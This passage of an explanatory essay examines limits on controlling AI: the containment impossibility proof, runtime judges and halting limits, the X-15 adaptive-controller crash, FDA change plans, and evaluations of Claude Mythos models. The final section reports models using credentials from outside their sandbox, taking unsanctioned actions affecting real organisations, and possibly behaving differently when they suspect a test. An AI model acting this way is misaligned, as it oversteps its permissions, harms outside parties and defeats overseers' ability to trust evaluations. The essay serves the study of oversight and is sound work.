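Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to AI. They assume that somebody has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D and always reports correctly whether running R on D will harm people. A gate could then allow only harmless programs to run. Their proof shows that the checker can't exist:

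1. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone while it is running.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

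Suppose a household robot searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture in arithmetic and will flood the kitchen if it finds one. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to certify the robot as safe, and would have to settle every such conjecture to certify every robot of this kind.

To apply an argument about arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that at least one action available to it harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

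This rules out one kind of control, a perfect check in advance. It doesn't rule out intervention, since a stop button ends HaltHarm whether or not T would have finished. It also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof within a day that the program is harmless, and rejects everything else. If its definition of harm is right, such a checker will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The remaining errors could all be rejections of harmless machines, which competing companies may not want to give up.

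Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape and then stop. The best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others behaved so irregularly that nobody could prove they would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best known program was the champion. A problem with no general solution can therefore be solved for every program of a given size. But Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the work grows without limit as programs get larger, and a five-state program is far smaller than any robot's software.

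### Programs that people can check

The most common reply is that nobody has to build an arbitrary program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, compares the theorem to the result that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. People have still proved particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise reason about particular programs every day, and they could design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

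Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully control a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which fits this reply. There are at most 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, so a computer can check the program's move in every one. He also calls controlling deterministic systems a much easier problem, solvable in theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as some used in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way. CSER denies that such a machine would need to run arbitrary programs, but grants that complex software may still be unpredictable in practice. It is still disputed whether engineers can make a system that is restricted enough to check and general enough to be useful, and the theorem doesn't settle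 this question.

Melo and colleagues propose choosing from systems that always halt. They assume a judge, a function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the system always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, people could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and use the judge to check each output. A door controller with twenty yes-or-no sensors has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, which a computer can easily check. But a system that takes a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many for any computer to try.

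An easier method is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and to replace every rejected output with a safe default. The combined system then never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the inner system has learned, provided that the inner system always halts and can't alter the judge. The household robot could have a fixed routine that checks every movement before the motors carry it out, and keeps the robot still if the movement is too fast or too forceful. The routine would stay the same while the robot learned for ten years, and nobody would have to predict what the robot would learn.

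The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Engineers can write a rule about speed, but a rule about whether turning away visitors is good for the grandfather would require the knowledge that the family couldn't write down. Standing still can also be unsafe, for example if the robot is holding the grandfather's arm on the stairs.

Loops can also break the guarantee. A language model always finishes a reply, because developers limit its length, but an agent that repeatedly calls the model until the task seems finished may never stop. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, a limit they compare to mortality. They want only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one. They also suggest giving the system a utility of U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), the reward for reaching a state minus a penalty that keeps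 rising with time. The counter seems safer, since it stops the system regardless of its goal.

A household robot could halt every night and start again in the morning. If it kept its memories, they would become part of the next day's input, and a complete check of its alignment would have to cover every history a family could give it over ten years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but doesn't make it easy to check or ensure that a system is aligned.

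Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that full control of sufficiently general agents is impossible, and that people should let agents with different aims keep each other in check. They ran ten ethical debates in which a person or contrarian models tried to change the other models' opinions. Open models changed their opinions often and commercial ones rarely, and the researchers think the greater variety among open models makes for resilience. But an agent that a stranger can persuade is harder for its owner to control, and shifting opinions in a debate are weak evidence that rival agents would prevent real harm.

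### An adaptive controller on the X-15

Engineers combined fixed designs with limited adaptation long before language models existed. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. The third X-15 built had an adaptive flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

A flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot wants and moves the control surfaces to reduce the error. Its gain, *g*, determines how far it moves them for a given error. In a simple model, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − *ge*, where *e* measures how strongly the surfaces affect the aircraft's motion. In thin air, where *e* is 0.1, a gain of 10 removes the error in one step. If the aircraft falls into denser air, where *e* is 0.25, and the gain stays at 10, each correction multiplies the error by −1.5. An error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4,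 so the controller makes the aircraft swing more and more violently. The MH-96 was supposed to prevent this by raising its gain until a small oscillation appeared and then lowering it.

This worked on dozens of flights, including one in 1963 that reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off his heading, probably because he misread an instrument, and the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin, but the MH-96 then went into an oscillation that kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

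The accident board blamed the spin on the drift in heading and the break-up on the oscillation. The controllers on the ground had no display of the aircraft's heading, so the board recommended giving them one. The MH-96 was far less adaptable than a household robot, and a trained pilot and a ground team supervised it. It still failed when several unusual things happened at once, and the people who might have helped lacked the information they needed.

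The crash doesn't rule out controlling adaptive systems. By 1980, control theorists had proved that some adaptive controllers remain stable under certain conditions. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that small effects missing from the mathematical model, such as a slight delay in a motor, could make these controllers unstable. Later designs allowed for such effects. The proofs were correct, but their usefulness depended on how well their assumptions described the aircraft.

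### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face a slower version of the same problem. Retraining a program that looks for strokes in brain scans may improve it, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new review. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

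The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals.

Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer retrain the stroke program on images from a new scanner, but requires the new version to find the stroke in at least 95% of 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it. The new version may go to hospitals if it passes this test; otherwise the old version stays in use. The plan doesn't cover changing the program to look for tumours as well.

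Here the initial design includes rules about what later experience may alter, and someone outside the company has approved them. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the manufacturer tests the particular version it has and nobody needs to predict what retraining will do to an arbitrary program. These tests provide evidence from a sample, not a proof. Even if a version made no dangerous errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the patient population changes, that estimate may no longer apply.

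Such a plan would be harder to write for a household robot, since nobody can list everything a family might teach it. But the maker could set different rules for different kinds of learning. It might let the robot pick up recipes freely but require a new test before the robot changed how it handled medicine or whom it let into the house. This would fall far short of full control, but it would have caught the robot's new habit of turning away the grandfather's visitors before it took effect.

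### Testing a model that suspects a test

Advanced language models can suspect that they are being tested, unlike a program that reads brain scans. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported the drop.

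Anthropic had good reason to run such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models states that, after this and similar incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

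A fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but it isn't full control. An agent that met fifty such situations, each with an independent 3.1% risk, would have about a 79% chance of overstepping at least once. Real sandboxes should be stronger than the weakened one, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But AISI's own tests suggest a reason it could be higher.

AISI has published its general approach to such tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The study also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

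Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the model was equally suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox. Several very different models would then produce the same result:

| Oversteps when it suspects a test | Oversteps when it doesn't | Result in the sandbox test | Rate in real use, if it never suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 3.1% | 30% |
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 3.2% | 1% | 3.1% | 1% |

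The sandbox test can't distinguish between these models because 96% of its evidence comes from cases where the model suspects it is being tested. More scenarios of the same kind would make the 3.1% more precise but wouldn't show which row is true. The two real figures come from different tests by different organisations, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway.

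A model may be less careful when it takes everything for an exercise than when it thinks the consequences are real. That possibility explains the last row, which may look odd because people usually behave better when someone is watching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

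To find the right row, researchers need to measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did examine the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits, and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 overstepped in 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, which is slight evidence that the difference in awareness doesn't explain the low rates. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they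 knew they were being evaluated.

The problem may be worst in the tests whose results matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier Mythos model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. The institute wants control to depend less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and periodically renewing their authorisation. This resembles the FDA's plans, but adds permission that can expire.

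Watching models in use also has limits. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, it found three and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. Such searches can find incidents only after they happen. To block a harmful action, a monitor has to recognise it in time. Developers often use one AI model to do this by reading another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
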